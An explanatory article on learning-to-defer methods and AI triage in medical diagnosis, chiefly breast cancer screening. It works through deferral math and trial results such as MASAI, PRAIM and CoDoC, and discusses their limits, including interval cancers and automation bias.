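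The best rule is to send each case to the AI or the clinician, whichever is more likely to be right. This is hard to follow because it requires predicting which will be right before anyone knows the answer.

### What routing can gain on 1,000 cases

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases of three kinds. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of case | Number | Clinician gets right | AI gets right | Better of the two |
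|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 700 | 98%, or 686 | 98%, or 686 | 686 |
| Hard for the clinician | 200 | 60%, or 120 | 85%, or 170 | 170 |
| Hard for the AI | 100 | 85%, or 85 | 50%, or 50 | 85 |
| All | 1,000 | 891 | 906 | 941 |

A perfect deferral rule gets 941 cases right, 50 more than the clinician alone and 35 more than the AI alone. None of the gain comes from the easy cases.

Now suppose the 300 hard cases are equally hard for the AI and the clinician, and both get 70% of them right. The total is 896 correct answers whoever takes the hard cases, so routing gains nothing. If the AI were slightly better on every hard case, the clinic should let it answer all of them, so it would not need to choose case by case. Routing helps only if each is more accurate than the other on some cases, which is less likely when they make the same errors.

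Real deferral rules misplace some cases. If the rule misplaces a random fifth of the hard cases, the total falls from 941 to 924. If it misplaces more than about 41% of them, the clinic would do better to use the AI for every case.

### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

The oldest rules of this kind ignore the clinician. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace them to Chow, who in 1970 studied programs that may decline to answer. A wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs a fixed amount, c. If the program's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the program should answer when

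1 − p ≤ c, which means p ≥ 1 − c

With c at 0.2, it answers whenever it is at least 80% sure.

Suppose the AI in the example can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right on each kind of case. With c at 0.2, it declines only the 100 cases on which it is 50% sure, and when the clinician takes those, the total is the perfect 941. With c at 0.1, it also declines the 200 cases on which it is 85% sure, and the clinician gets only 60% of those right. The total drops to 891, worse than if the AI had never declined anything. Chow's rule can't account for this because c is the same for every case, regardless of how well the clinician does on it.

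Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed cost with the clinician's own errors and called the result learning to defer. Write s = 1 if the AI passes a case on and s = 0 if it answers. The two methods then minimise these totals over all the training cases:

reject option: sum of (1 − s) × (AI's loss) + s × c

learning to defer: sum of (1 − s) × (AI's loss) + s × (clinician's loss)

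A loss is a number that grows as an answer gets worse. If the clinician's loss is the same on every case, the two totals are equivalent, so Chow's version is a special case of the newer one.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma-detecting AI that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A reject option would pass these lesions to the doctor because the AI is uncertain about them. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the AI should answer anyway. A doctor who can order more tests may also do better than the AI on lesions where the AI is fairly confident. In that case, the AI should pass on more cases than it would based on its uncertainty alone.

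### The decision rule and the training objective

Mozannar and Sontag write the error of the whole system as

L(h, r) = average of [ 1{h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y and r(x) = 1} ]

Here x is the AI's input, y is the true diagnosis, m is the clinician's answer and h(x) is the AI's answer. The rule r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the clinician and 0 if the AI answers. Each 1{...} equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The system's error is the share of all cases that go to the AI and are answered wrongly, plus the share that go to the clinician and are answered wrongly.

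The rule with the lowest error is to defer when

highest P(y | x) ≤ P(m = y | x)

The left side is the AI's chance of being right on this case, and the right side is the clinician's. As written, the rule also defers ties, so it would send the 700 easy cases to the clinician. Mozannar and Sontag allow for a penalty each time the clinician reads a case. With a small penalty, the AI takes the easy cases and the clinician reads only 100 of the 1,000. A penalty above 0.35 outweighs the clinician's lead on those 100 cases, so the AI answers everything.

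A computer cannot easily minimise L directly, because counting errors gives it no hint of which small adjustment would help. Mozannar and Sontag therefore train the AI on a smoother substitute. Alongside one output for each diagnosis, the AI gets an extra output for "defer", and the outputs (written q) always add up to 1. The loss for one training case is

−log q(true diagnosis) − 1{m = y} × log q(defer)

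Training always pushes up the output for the true diagnosis. If the clinician got the case right, it also pushes up "defer".

With unlimited data, the outputs converge to P(y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)) for each diagnosis and P(m = y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)) for "defer". The denominators are equal, so picking the largest output follows the rule above. Suppose a case is hard for the AI, with two possible diagnoses at probability 0.50 each, and the clinician has a 0.85 chance of being right. Each diagnosis gets 0.50 / 1.85 = 0.27 and "defer" gets 0.85 / 1.85 = 0.46, so the clinician answers. If a case is instead hard for the clinician, who has a 0.60 chance of being right, and the AI's best diagnosis has probability 0.85, that diagnosis gets 0.85 / 1.60 = 0.53 and "defer" gets 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.38, so the AI answers.

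A developer could instead train the AI in the ordinary way, train a separate model to predict whether the clinician will be right, and give each case to whichever is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag agree that this works in principle but show that it can fail when the AI can learn only a limited range of rules. In their toy example, the expert is always right on the larger of two groups of cases, and the AI can only separate diagnoses with a straight line. Trained alone, the AI fits one line to both groups, and that line suits neither. Trained together with the deferral rule, it leaves the larger group to the expert and learns the smaller one well.

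### Predicting doctors' errors and moving their time

Handing cases to an AI also frees doctors to spend longer on the rest. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat this as a budgeting problem. Let g(x) be the AI's expected error on image x and f(x, k) the doctors' expected error when k of them grade it. The clinic splits the images into a set S for the AI and a set T for the doctors, and minimises

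sum over S of g(x) + sum over T of f(x, k)

while the gradings in T add up to no more than its budget. If it can afford 1,000 gradings for 1,000 images and gives the AI 500, each of the others can have two doctors. The images that go to the AI are those with the highest triage score, f(x, k) − g(x), where the doctors are likeliest to do worse than the AI.

Raghu and colleagues tested deferral on photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for damage caused by diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs and the AI on about 4%. Splitting the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The doctors were the better choice on about 5% of the photographs.

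The weak point was predicting the doctors' errors. Raghu and colleagues trained one small network to predict the AI's errors and another to predict whether doctors would disagree, as a stand-in for their errors. As with the Oslo mammograms, disagreement doesn't identify the cases that nearly everyone gets wrong. The gain was much larger than with these predictions when they sorted the photographs by the doctors' actual errors, which no clinic could know in advance. They suggest that better predictions of who will err might help more than a slightly more accurate AI.

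The AI also made no errors on the 44% of photographs with the most favourable triage scores. This could justify letting the AI assess such photographs alone, even for someone who considers an AI's error far worse than a doctor's, but the test set was small and the AI could still make errors on them in a clinic.

### CoDoC in breast and tuberculosis screening

Hospitals usually buy an AI that they cannot retrain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a rule for such systems that uses only the AI's confidence score to decide when to defer to the clinician. To set it up, a hospital needs past cases with the score, the clinician's decision and a confirmed diagnosis. CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinician did better at each score, and defers in the ranges where the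 clinician did. It smooths these estimates because, when there are few cancers, a handful of lucky readings could otherwise determine where a range begins. A weight sets how much sensitivity counts against specificity.

The largest test used past screening mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
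| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with two readers, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last row is the most convincing. Compared with two readers, CoDoC would have found about three more cancers, recalled about 200 fewer healthy women, and reduced readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but these specificities imply about 20%.

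The other settings involve trade-offs that Dvijotham and colleagues play down. With two readers and the setting that favours sensitivity, CoDoC would have found about 14 more cancers but recalled about 250 more healthy women. They count the specificity as no worse because they allowed a margin of five percentage points, which in screening is about 500 extra recalls for every 10,000 healthy women. They also say that CoDoC with one reader was more accurate than two readers while using only 15% of one reader's time. That setting had a sensitivity of 64.4%, so it would have missed about 13 more cancers than the two readers did.

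In an American test with another company's AI, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. The sensitivity figure is based on only about 30 cancers.

Deferral gains little when clinicians do not clearly outperform the AI in any range of its scores, as happened with two AI systems in the tuberculosis test. It used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, which radiologists and five commercial AI systems had read to decide who should have a laboratory test. CoDoC improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the systems, with almost the same sensitivity, but did not improve the two best. To see whether a more flexible rule would have helped, the researchers let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of the score and fitted it directly to the test data, which would normally exaggerate its performance. Even so,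 the two systems barely improved. A rule that used the X-ray itself might still find cases worth deferring, because two patients with the same score can be very different.

### Decision referral in German breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a rule with two thresholds. Mammograms that score below the lower threshold count as normal, and those above the upper one trigger a warning that the team calls a safety net. A radiologist decides on those in between without seeing the AI's result. The AI came from Vara, a Berlin company that funded the study and employed several of its authors.

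The team had 1,193,197 mammography examinations from eight German screening sites. They developed the AI and set the thresholds on data from six sites, then tested the rule on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from the other two. They weighted the results to match the share of cancers in real screening.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
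| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone was worse than the radiologist on both measures, but the combination was better than either. The AI was far more accurate when its confidence was high than when it was low. Its area under the curve was 0.982 on the examinations it would have decided itself, compared with 0.951 on all examinations. The rule correctly cleared 63% of examinations without a radiologist. Other thresholds gave results from 86.8% sensitivity and 95.9% specificity to 93.3% sensitivity and 91.0% specificity, so a screening programme could choose its own balance between the two.

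These sensitivities look much higher than CoDoC's because the data contain only cancers that the screening programme caught. The data leave out interval cancers and cancers that both radiologists missed, so the study cannot measure how often the AI would also miss them. The British test of CoDoC did include cancers diagnosed later.

Both studies estimated the effect of deferral from decisions that radiologists had made while reading every mammogram, and assumed they would decide the same way if they read only the deferred ones. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every clearance and every warning. But they plan to show radiologists a prefilled normal report for each cleared examination, and a warning if they rate an examination as harmless when the AI finds it suspicious. This would turn deferral back into a decision aid, and radiologists might dismiss correct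 warnings, as they did with CAD prompts. The calculated gain does not account for this. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that when German radiologists later used AI of this general kind in everyday screening, they still looked at the mammograms it had tagged as normal.

### Confidence scores on new data

An AI's confidence scores can stay high even when unfamiliar patients or a different X-ray machine cause it to make more mistakes. Suppose that at a new hospital the AI gets only 55% of the 200 clinician-hard cases right, but its scores still suggest 85%. The rule keeps sending it those cases, and the total correct falls to 686 + 110 + 85 = 881, compared with 891 for the hospital's clinicians alone.

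The usual response is to refit the deferral rule on local cases and leave the AI unchanged. Dvijotham and colleagues tried this at an American screening centre whose data had not been used to train the AI, and where the AI was clearly less accurate. After they refitted their rule, CoDoC, on 8,783 local examinations, its sensitivity was 6.9 points higher than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2). At another setting, its specificity was 3.2 points higher. It also more than halved the number of readings. They report that CoDoC still outperformed both the AI and the radiologists when refitted on only 40 local cases.

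This is encouraging, but it assumes that someone knows the AI has moved to a new setting. Software updates and new equipment can change its accuracy without anyone noticing. Refitting also requires confirmed diagnoses, and in screening some of those take years to obtain.

### Clinicians who see only the leftovers

In the invented clinic, the clinician scored 85% on the cases that are hard for the AI when she read all 1,000 cases. With deferral, she might read only the 100 hard ones. She could do better with more time for each, as Raghu and colleagues hoped, or worse because the mix of cases has changed.

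Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays, where 3.21% of the training images showed a pneumothorax. When set to defer 10% of all images, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax. If pneumothorax was as common in the test images as in the training images, it would appear in roughly one in seven deferred images, compared with one in 31 overall.

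The team then ran a live experiment with 226 non-clinicians. Each participant sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth, all chosen from those that a deferral method had passed to humans. Some people got an even mix and others got mostly one kind. Those with a lopsided mix were less accurate on the common kind, whichever kind that was. Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a more even split and began to doubt their correct answers when the same one kept coming up. This explanation is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

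A radiologist doesn't expect half her patients to be ill, so she may not make this mistake. A more familiar mistake is missing a target because it is rare. Deferral could reduce that mistake by sending her a higher share of patients with the disease. Still, the experiment is direct evidence against the assumption that people answer a case equally well whatever other cases they are sent.

The size of the problem depends on the deferral rule. Leibig and colleagues report that cancer was about as common among the examinations their AI referred to radiologists as among all examinations, because the AI removed both the clearest normal examinations and the clearest cancers. A clinic could also mix some easy cases into the deferred ones, but it would save less time.

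The deferred cases may also be hard for people. In August 2025, Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues published a deferral rule that uses a separate estimate of the AI's uncertainty. According to RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, two radiologists read the uncertain examinations and the AI alone decides the rest. *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* (Allegretto) reports that this cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection. But Verboom said that radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about. Deferral could still help on these examinations if the AI did worse than the two radiologists, but a hospital should not expect its radiologists to be as accurate on them as they are on average.

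### Too few recorded answers from clinicians

An ordinary diagnostic AI learns from images and diagnoses, but a deferral rule also needs a record of what clinicians said about the same images, which few collections include. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) say in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* that researchers usually simulate the clinicians instead. Researchers choose where a simulated clinician makes mistakes, so such a test cannot show whether real clinicians and an AI fail on different cases.

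Another answer is to pool the decisions of many clinicians. Madras and colleagues argued that people's decisions share enough patterns for a rule to work for new clinicians. Results from CoDoC give this some support. On the British mammograms, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose decisions were not used to fit it, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity.

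Sun and colleagues tested pooling on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without an AI's predictions. No fixed group of radiologists had read every image, so the team combined the available answers for each one. They compared ordinary deferral with a version that can also send the radiologist a case together with the AI's prediction. This third option suits an aid that helps on some cases and harms on others, because the rule can withhold the prediction where it would mislead.

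| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with the AI | 92.3% |
| Ordinary deferral | 92.0% |
| Deferral with the third option | 97.5% |

Ordinary deferral gained nothing, and Sun and colleagues suspect that there were too few data for it to learn when to choose the AI over the radiologists. If the last row is right, the third option removed about two-thirds of the errors. This needs confirming, because one version of the rule reached 97.5% when its only input was which of 14 findings was in question. Without the X-ray or the AI's score, that version had to make the same choice for every patient on a given finding, so its gain could not have come from telling hard patients from easy ones.

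The third option also helped when the team repeated the test on two larger collections, but there they had to simulate both the AI and the radiologists' AI-assisted answers. Even in the smaller set, the "radiologist" was a combination of several people, who together are probably more accurate than most of them would be alone.

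## Triage: AI scores that decide how many people read a mammogram

Under deferral, some patients get an answer from the AI alone. In the largest screening trials, at least one person still reads every mammogram, and an AI score determines whether a second person does too. Researchers call this triage, a term that covers any use of an AI score to decide how much human reading, if any, a case gets.

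When two people read each mammogram, the second rarely finds a cancer that the first missed. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which the second reader found 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one per 2,300 mammograms. If an AI could tell which mammograms need a second reading, a programme could skip most of the other second readings and miss very few additional cancers.

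### One reader or two in the Swedish MASAI trial

Lång's team tested this in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned each new examination from four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. Sixteen radiologists in Malmö read the mammograms and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

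The AI, a commercial system called Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Its makers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. The table shows how the score determined the number of radiologists who read the mammogram, and what they found in the AI group among the first 80,000 women in the trial.

| AI score | Readers | Marks on suspicious areas | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
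|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | one | no | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | one | yes | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | two | yes | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists saw the score for every examination, but they looked at the images before switching on the system's marks. The system also flagged the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 189 of the 490 women flagged, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

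Most designs try to limit automation bias, but Lång and colleagues wanted to use it. They expected low scores to make radiologists slower to recall healthy women and high scores to make them less likely to miss a cancer. Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a faint density is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. At the detection rates in the table, the density would mean a 61% chance of cancer at a score of 10 and 0.4% at a score of 1 to 7. If the AI has already weighed the density and judged it harmless, the radiologist is right to be reassured. If the AI has overlooked it, the low score carries no information about it. The chance of cancer would then be about 9%, given five cancers per 1,000 women, and dismissing the density could be a mistake.

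The team concluded that the scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias, because 1.5% of women in each group were recalled unnecessarily. But this only rules out a rise in false alarms. A radiologist who was too reassured by a low score would miss cancers, and her false alarms would stay the same or fall.

### More cancers found with 44% fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women in the trial.

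| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Invasive | 217 | 270 |
| In situ | 45 | 68 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Screen readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The 8% rise in recalls was not statistically significant. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, whereas older CAD had seemed to add only in situ cancers. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, the kind that doctors worry about most.

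Almost all the reduction in work came from dropping second readings. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group needed 36,886 fewer readings than the other group, and 36,815 women in the AI group had a score between 1 and 9, which called for only one reading. Nobody measured the time saved, which would be smaller if AI marks made each reading take longer.

Removing a reader cannot increase the number of cancers found, so the extra detections must be due to the scores, the marks or the attention that radiologists gave to high-risk examinations. The trial tested all of these together with the cut in reading, so it could show an overall gain even if single reading missed some cancers in the low-score group that a second reader would have found.

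### Risk and difficulty

An AI score estimates the probability that a woman has cancer, not how difficult her mammogram is to read. A mammogram can have a high score and be easy to read, or a low score and be hard to read, as four invented examples illustrate.

| Mammogram | AI score | Readers who get it wrong | Readers under the MASAI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, obvious cancer | 10 | 0% | two |
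| Faint cancer | 4 | 80% | one |
| Harmless scar that resembles cancer | 10 | 40% | two |
| Plainly normal breast | 1 | 0% | one |

Under AI triage, a faint cancer is seen by only one reader, who also knows that the AI scored the mammogram as low risk, while the second reader is assigned to obvious cancers that either reader would have found alone.

Sorting by risk can still be sensible, because a second reader is likely to find more missed cancers where cancer is more common. Suppose 1,000 women with a score of 10 have 50 visible cancers between them, and the first reader misses ten. If a second reader catches half of those, she finds one extra cancer for every 200 mammograms. Another 9,000 women have lower scores and only ten visible cancers, which are harder to see. The first reader misses six of these and the second catches two, or one extra cancer for every 4,500 mammograms. A programme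 that gives a second reader only to the women who score 10 finds five of the seven extra cancers and avoids nine-tenths of the second readings, but the two cancers it misses are both faint.

Real data show a similar pattern. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested an AI with a ten-level score on examinations that two radiologists had already read. The sample included 1,254 cancers.

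| AI score | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Share not found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 26 | 109 | 81% |
| 8 or 9 | 43 | 74 | 63% |
| 10 | 880 | 122 | 12% |

Both radiologists had also cleared the woman more often when her score was lower. Older tools had the same pattern of shared errors, although many of the interval cancers probably did not show on the mammogram, so additional readers would not have found them.

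The same data give a rough estimate of how many cancers the second reader adds at low scores. Radiologists found 69 cancers at scores below 10, and 21 of these had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists. A single reader chosen at random would have missed about half of those 21, or roughly ten (about 1%) of the 949 cancers found at screening. This assumes that a reader working alone who sees a low score is as careful as one who doesn't know the score.

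A better AI will not necessarily narrow the gap between cancers found at screening and interval cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version of one system improved only on cancers that radiologists were already finding. It gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one.

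### Why interval cancers are the main test

If a radiologist misses a faint cancer in the low-score group, the programme's detection rate can still look fine because the AI helps find other cancers. The missed cancer may be found only later, as an interval cancer. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

MASAI's main outcome was therefore the interval-cancer rate. The team decided in advance to call AI-supported reading non-inferior, or acceptably close to double reading, if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts after two years of follow-up.

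| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Invasive | 89 | 75 |
| Large | 48 | 38 |
| Aggressive subtype | 59 | 43 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

The announcement presented this as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the difference could easily be chance. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, gives a p-value of 0.41. The counts imply a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from a third fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which is just inside the 20% limit. By the same rough calculation, none of the three subgroup differences is significant on its own. The trial shows that cutting readings by 44% did no serious damage overall, which is a good result, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

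The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so the AI group had 65 more cancers in total, when two randomly chosen groups should have had about the same number. Some of the 65 may be due to chance, and some are probably cancers that double reading will find at the next round. Others may be cancers that would never have caused symptoms. If all 65 were of this last kind, sensitivity without them would be 273 of 355, or 77%, and the gain would be about three points instead of nearly seven. The next screening round should help to distinguish these explanations.

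Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hard to read, sensitivity was also higher with AI (71.1%) than without it (60%), according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

The published interval-cancer totals aren't enough to tell whether the low-score women did worse. Retrospective studies of the same AI version had found that about 45% of interval cancers have a score of 10, which would be about 42 of the 93 in the double-reading group. The last two columns below are invented, and both fit the trial's result.

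| Interval cancers | Double reading | AI harmless at low scores | AI harmful at low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 10 | 42 | 31 | 21 |
| Score 1 to 9 | 51 | 51 | 61 |
| All | 93 | 82 | 82 |

In the last column, ten women with low scores miss an earlier diagnosis because of single reading, and gains elsewhere hide this loss. Lång told Allegretto that her team is now running the AI on the mammograms of the double-reading group. This would let the team compare women with low scores in both groups and determine which column is closer to the truth. The team is also checking which interval cancers were visible at screening.

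Until then, the cancers found at low scores give some reassurance. In the earlier studies, 10% to 13% of screen-detected cancers scored below 10. At that rate, about 20 to 26 of the 203 cancers in the double-reading group among the first 80,000 women would have scored below 10. Single readers in the AI group found 36 such cancers. But 30 of these had scores of 8 or 9, where the radiologists had marks to help them. At scores of 1 to 7, without marks, they found six, about as many as the Norwegian proportions would predict for two readers.

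### Germany's "normal" label and safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, the largest study of AI in everyday screening. PRAIM included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman.

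The AI came from the same Berlin company as the one Leibig's team tested and had the same kind of "safety net". It tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist and rated about 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist cleared one of the suspicious examinations, the safety net showed a warning with the area marked, and she could change her reading or dismiss the warning.

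Radiologists saw this warning for 2,233 women and accepted it for 1,077. The consensus conference recalled 541 of those, and 204 had cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 warnings, whereas the older CAD tools produced thousands of false prompts for each useful one. The PRAIM team writes that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have found some of them, so 204 is an upper limit. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 dismissed warnings were correct, but the team plans to check after two to three years of follow-up.

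### Choosing when to use the AI

In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each examination whether to report it in the AI's viewer or in their usual software, so the study was not randomised. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI's viewer.

During the study, the team learned that some radiologists looked at the worklist first, used the AI's viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, and then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because the old software could enlarge all four views at once and made it easier to share annotations with colleagues who also used it.

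A hypothetical example shows how this affects the comparison. A radiologist has 2,000 mammograms. The AI tags 1,200 as normal, and none of those women has cancer. The other 800 include eight cancers. She reads all the tagged mammograms and 200 of the others with the AI, and the remaining 600 without it. She finds every cancer, with or without the AI.

| | With the AI | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
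| Mammograms | 1,400 | 600 |
| Cancers found | 2 | 6 |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 1.4 | 10 |

In this hypothetical case, the AI appears to make the radiologist seven times worse at finding cancer, though it makes no difference. The imbalance was smaller in the real study, where the AI had tagged 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal, against 53.3% in the control group.

To correct for this, the researchers weighted the examinations so that the two groups had the same mix of radiologists and of normal tags. The result depends heavily on this weighting.

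| Per 1,000 women | With the AI | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with the AI (5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled slightly fewer women. Before it, they had recalled more.

The correction may be incomplete, because it separates examinations only by whether they have a normal tag, and those without one range from mildly uncertain to highly suspicious. Among examinations without the tag, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group were suspicious enough for the safety net. That difference might come from the mix of sites, which the weighting handles. If it remains after weighting, some of the extra cancers found in the AI group come from that group having more suspicious mammograms to start with. The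 researchers also ran a placebo analysis, which should find no effect if the method has removed the bias. It found an effect of 0.8%, but the range was −9.9% to +11.6%, so a bias of ten points either way remains possible. MASAI, a randomised trial, found 29% more cancers with AI, so PRAIM's gain is probably at least partly real.

### Whether readers look less carefully at "normal" mammograms

Mammograms tagged as normal may have taken less time to read only because they were easier. PRAIM allows a more direct check, because the researchers also had the AI's output for the control group's examinations.

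| Examinations the AI rated normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 100,000 | 53 | 80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists in the AI group were just as ready as the control group to question a normal-rated mammogram, so they had not stopped reading. But they found cancer only a little over half as often, with 20 cancers instead of the roughly 36 expected at the control group's rate. By a rough test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time.

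The gap could mean that radiologists who saw the tag missed more cancers, but switching between viewers could also produce it. A radiologist who spotted something on a tagged mammogram may have moved to her usual software to report it, and if the other reader was also using that software, the cancer would count in the control group. The figures cannot separate these explanations. Even if the tag caused all 16 missing cancers, they amount to 0.06 per 1,000 women in the AI group, against an estimated overall gain of one per 1,000. However, the women who lose would be different from the women who gain, and 16 delayed diagnoses would still matter.

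Lång and colleagues expect this kind of risk to grow. They warn that if trials show AI to be safe, radiologists may come to rely on it more than they did during the trials.

### Leaving low-score mammograms to the AI alone

If readers find almost no cancers at low scores, a programme might stop reading those mammograms altogether. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an earlier simulation by Dembrower and colleagues, based on the idea that a large share of women's mammograms could be left to AI alone without missing any cancers that a radiologist would have found. The larger studies can be used to estimate how many cancers this approach would miss.

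| | Share of examinations with low scores | Cancers readers found there | Share of all cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, AI group, scores 1 to 7 | 76% | 6 | 2.5% |
| PRAIM, AI group, tagged normal | 59% | 20 | 1.2% |
| PRAIM, control group, rated normal | 53% | 25 | 2.1% |
| Norwegian sample, scores 1 to 7 | 68% | 26 | 2.7% |

The PRAIM control group and the Norwegian sample give better estimates of how many cancers the AI would miss, because few or none of their readers had seen a reassuring label. At the PRAIM control rate, a programme that screened 100,000 women and relied on the AI alone for the 56,700 it rated normal would miss about 13 of nearly 600 cancers and need about 113,000 fewer readings.

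The PRAIM team estimated that if no radiologist had read the tagged examinations in the AI group, the gain in cancers found would have shrunk from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would have been 15.0% below the control group's instead of 2.5%. Readers had recalled 1,905 women from the tagged examinations and found cancer in only 20, or one in 95, so leaving these examinations unread would have spared many healthy women a recall.

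Like the deferral studies, this scenario assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they did before. It also ignores what readers learn from sources other than the image. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls at scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms that women had reported, such as a lump. An AI that uses only the mammogram would have cleared these women. The company updated PRAIM's AI models three times during the study. If nobody read the low-score images, a fault in an update might go unnoticed until interval cancers appeared.

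### Decisions in 2026 and the EDITH trial

All the large programmes in these studies have kept at least one human reader. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel notes that MASAI's 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but still concludes that the trial confirms AI-supported reading has a place in the future of screening.

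Some researchers use the AI's score only to add checks. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and a high enough score sent it to a consensus conference even if neither had flagged it. Every examination still has two readers, so this rule does not reduce their workload. A newer trial, ScreenTrustMRI, offered MRI to women with a normal mammogram and a high AI risk score. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an MRI scan. This could help find cancers that do not show on a mammogram, but not in women with low scores.

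Britain has chosen to run its own trial before deciding. The government's announcement, *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, described a planned study of nearly 700,000 women, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* said it would start in April. The health service launched the study, called EDITH, much later, on 23 November 2026, with Cambridge as the first of 30 sites, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*.

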